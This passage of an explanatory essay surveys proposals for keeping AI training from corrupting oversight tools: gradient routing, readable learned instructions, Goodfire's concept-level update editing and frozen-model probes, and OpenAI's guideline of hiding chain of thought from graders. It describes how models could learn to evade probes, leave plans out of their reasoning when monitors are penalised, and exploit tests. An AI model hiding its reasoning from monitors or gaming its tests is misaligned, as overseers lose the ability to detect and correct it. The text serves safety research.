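In the replies to Byrnes's essay, a commenter suggested *gradient routing*, a technique that controls which of a network's weights a given part of training may change. Developers would let a detector's reward change only the weights responsible for desires, not those responsible for beliefs. In the example of the stolen money, the reward could change $w_{\text{theft}}$ but not the computation that produces $b_{\text{theft}}$.

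It isn't clear that a large network has separate weights for desires, or that developers could create them without making it less capable. They might have to impose the division while the network first learns to predict text, or they might be able to find it afterwards. Even with separate weights, training could still affect the detector less directly, as Byrnes's correction describes. The commenter presented all of this as a research question.

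Another proposal in the same discussion keeps the model's weights fixed and has a program learn by rewriting the model's written instructions. People read the finished instructions to see what the program has learned. If they don't like the result, they can edit the instructions or change the training and start again. Training doesn't penalise the wording, so the program has no incentive to hide anything. This works only while people understand the language of the instructions as well as the model does.

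Goodfire, the company behind the hallucination probes, defends a broader use of such tools in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. It wants to break each update to a model into parts that match recognisable concepts and let developers choose which parts to keep. For example, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate learns both mathematics and pirate talk, but a developer might want only the mathematics. Simply removing the pirate part of each update fails because the model finds another way to learn pirate talk. Goodfire says it has methods that avoid this problem, and it groups them under the principle of not fighting the training process.

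Goodfire concedes that naive training against a probe makes the probe less effective, but cites its hallucination work, in which a probe on a frozen copy of the model stayed effective over billions of tokens of training. This is evidence that some designs can keep working, at least for hallucinations in a model of modest size. It is weaker evidence about agents that can plan around their overseers, which are Byrnes's concern. The company also suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, so that developers keep an independent check. That would work only if the two sets don't miss the same problems.

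OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives early guidelines for the evidence developers should have before they continue a large reinforcement learning run. One guideline, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports, is to keep a model's chain of thought out of the reward by hiding it from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade the people and programs that monitor it. Separate monitoring would look for misaligned actions and could pause a run before they led to harm.

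A grade for a chain of thought is behaviour-based, but the guideline is motivated by the same concern as the warnings about probes. Under other guidelines, developers should penalise models for exploiting their tests and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. During training, OpenAI also evaluates how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

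This policy preserves overseers' ability to monitor the model, but the grader can't penalise a breach that shows up only in the chain of thought, so the model earns the same reward as if it had done nothing wrong. If developers respond by penalising whatever the monitor finds, the monitor's findings become part of the reward, and the model has an incentive to leave its plans out of the chain of thought.
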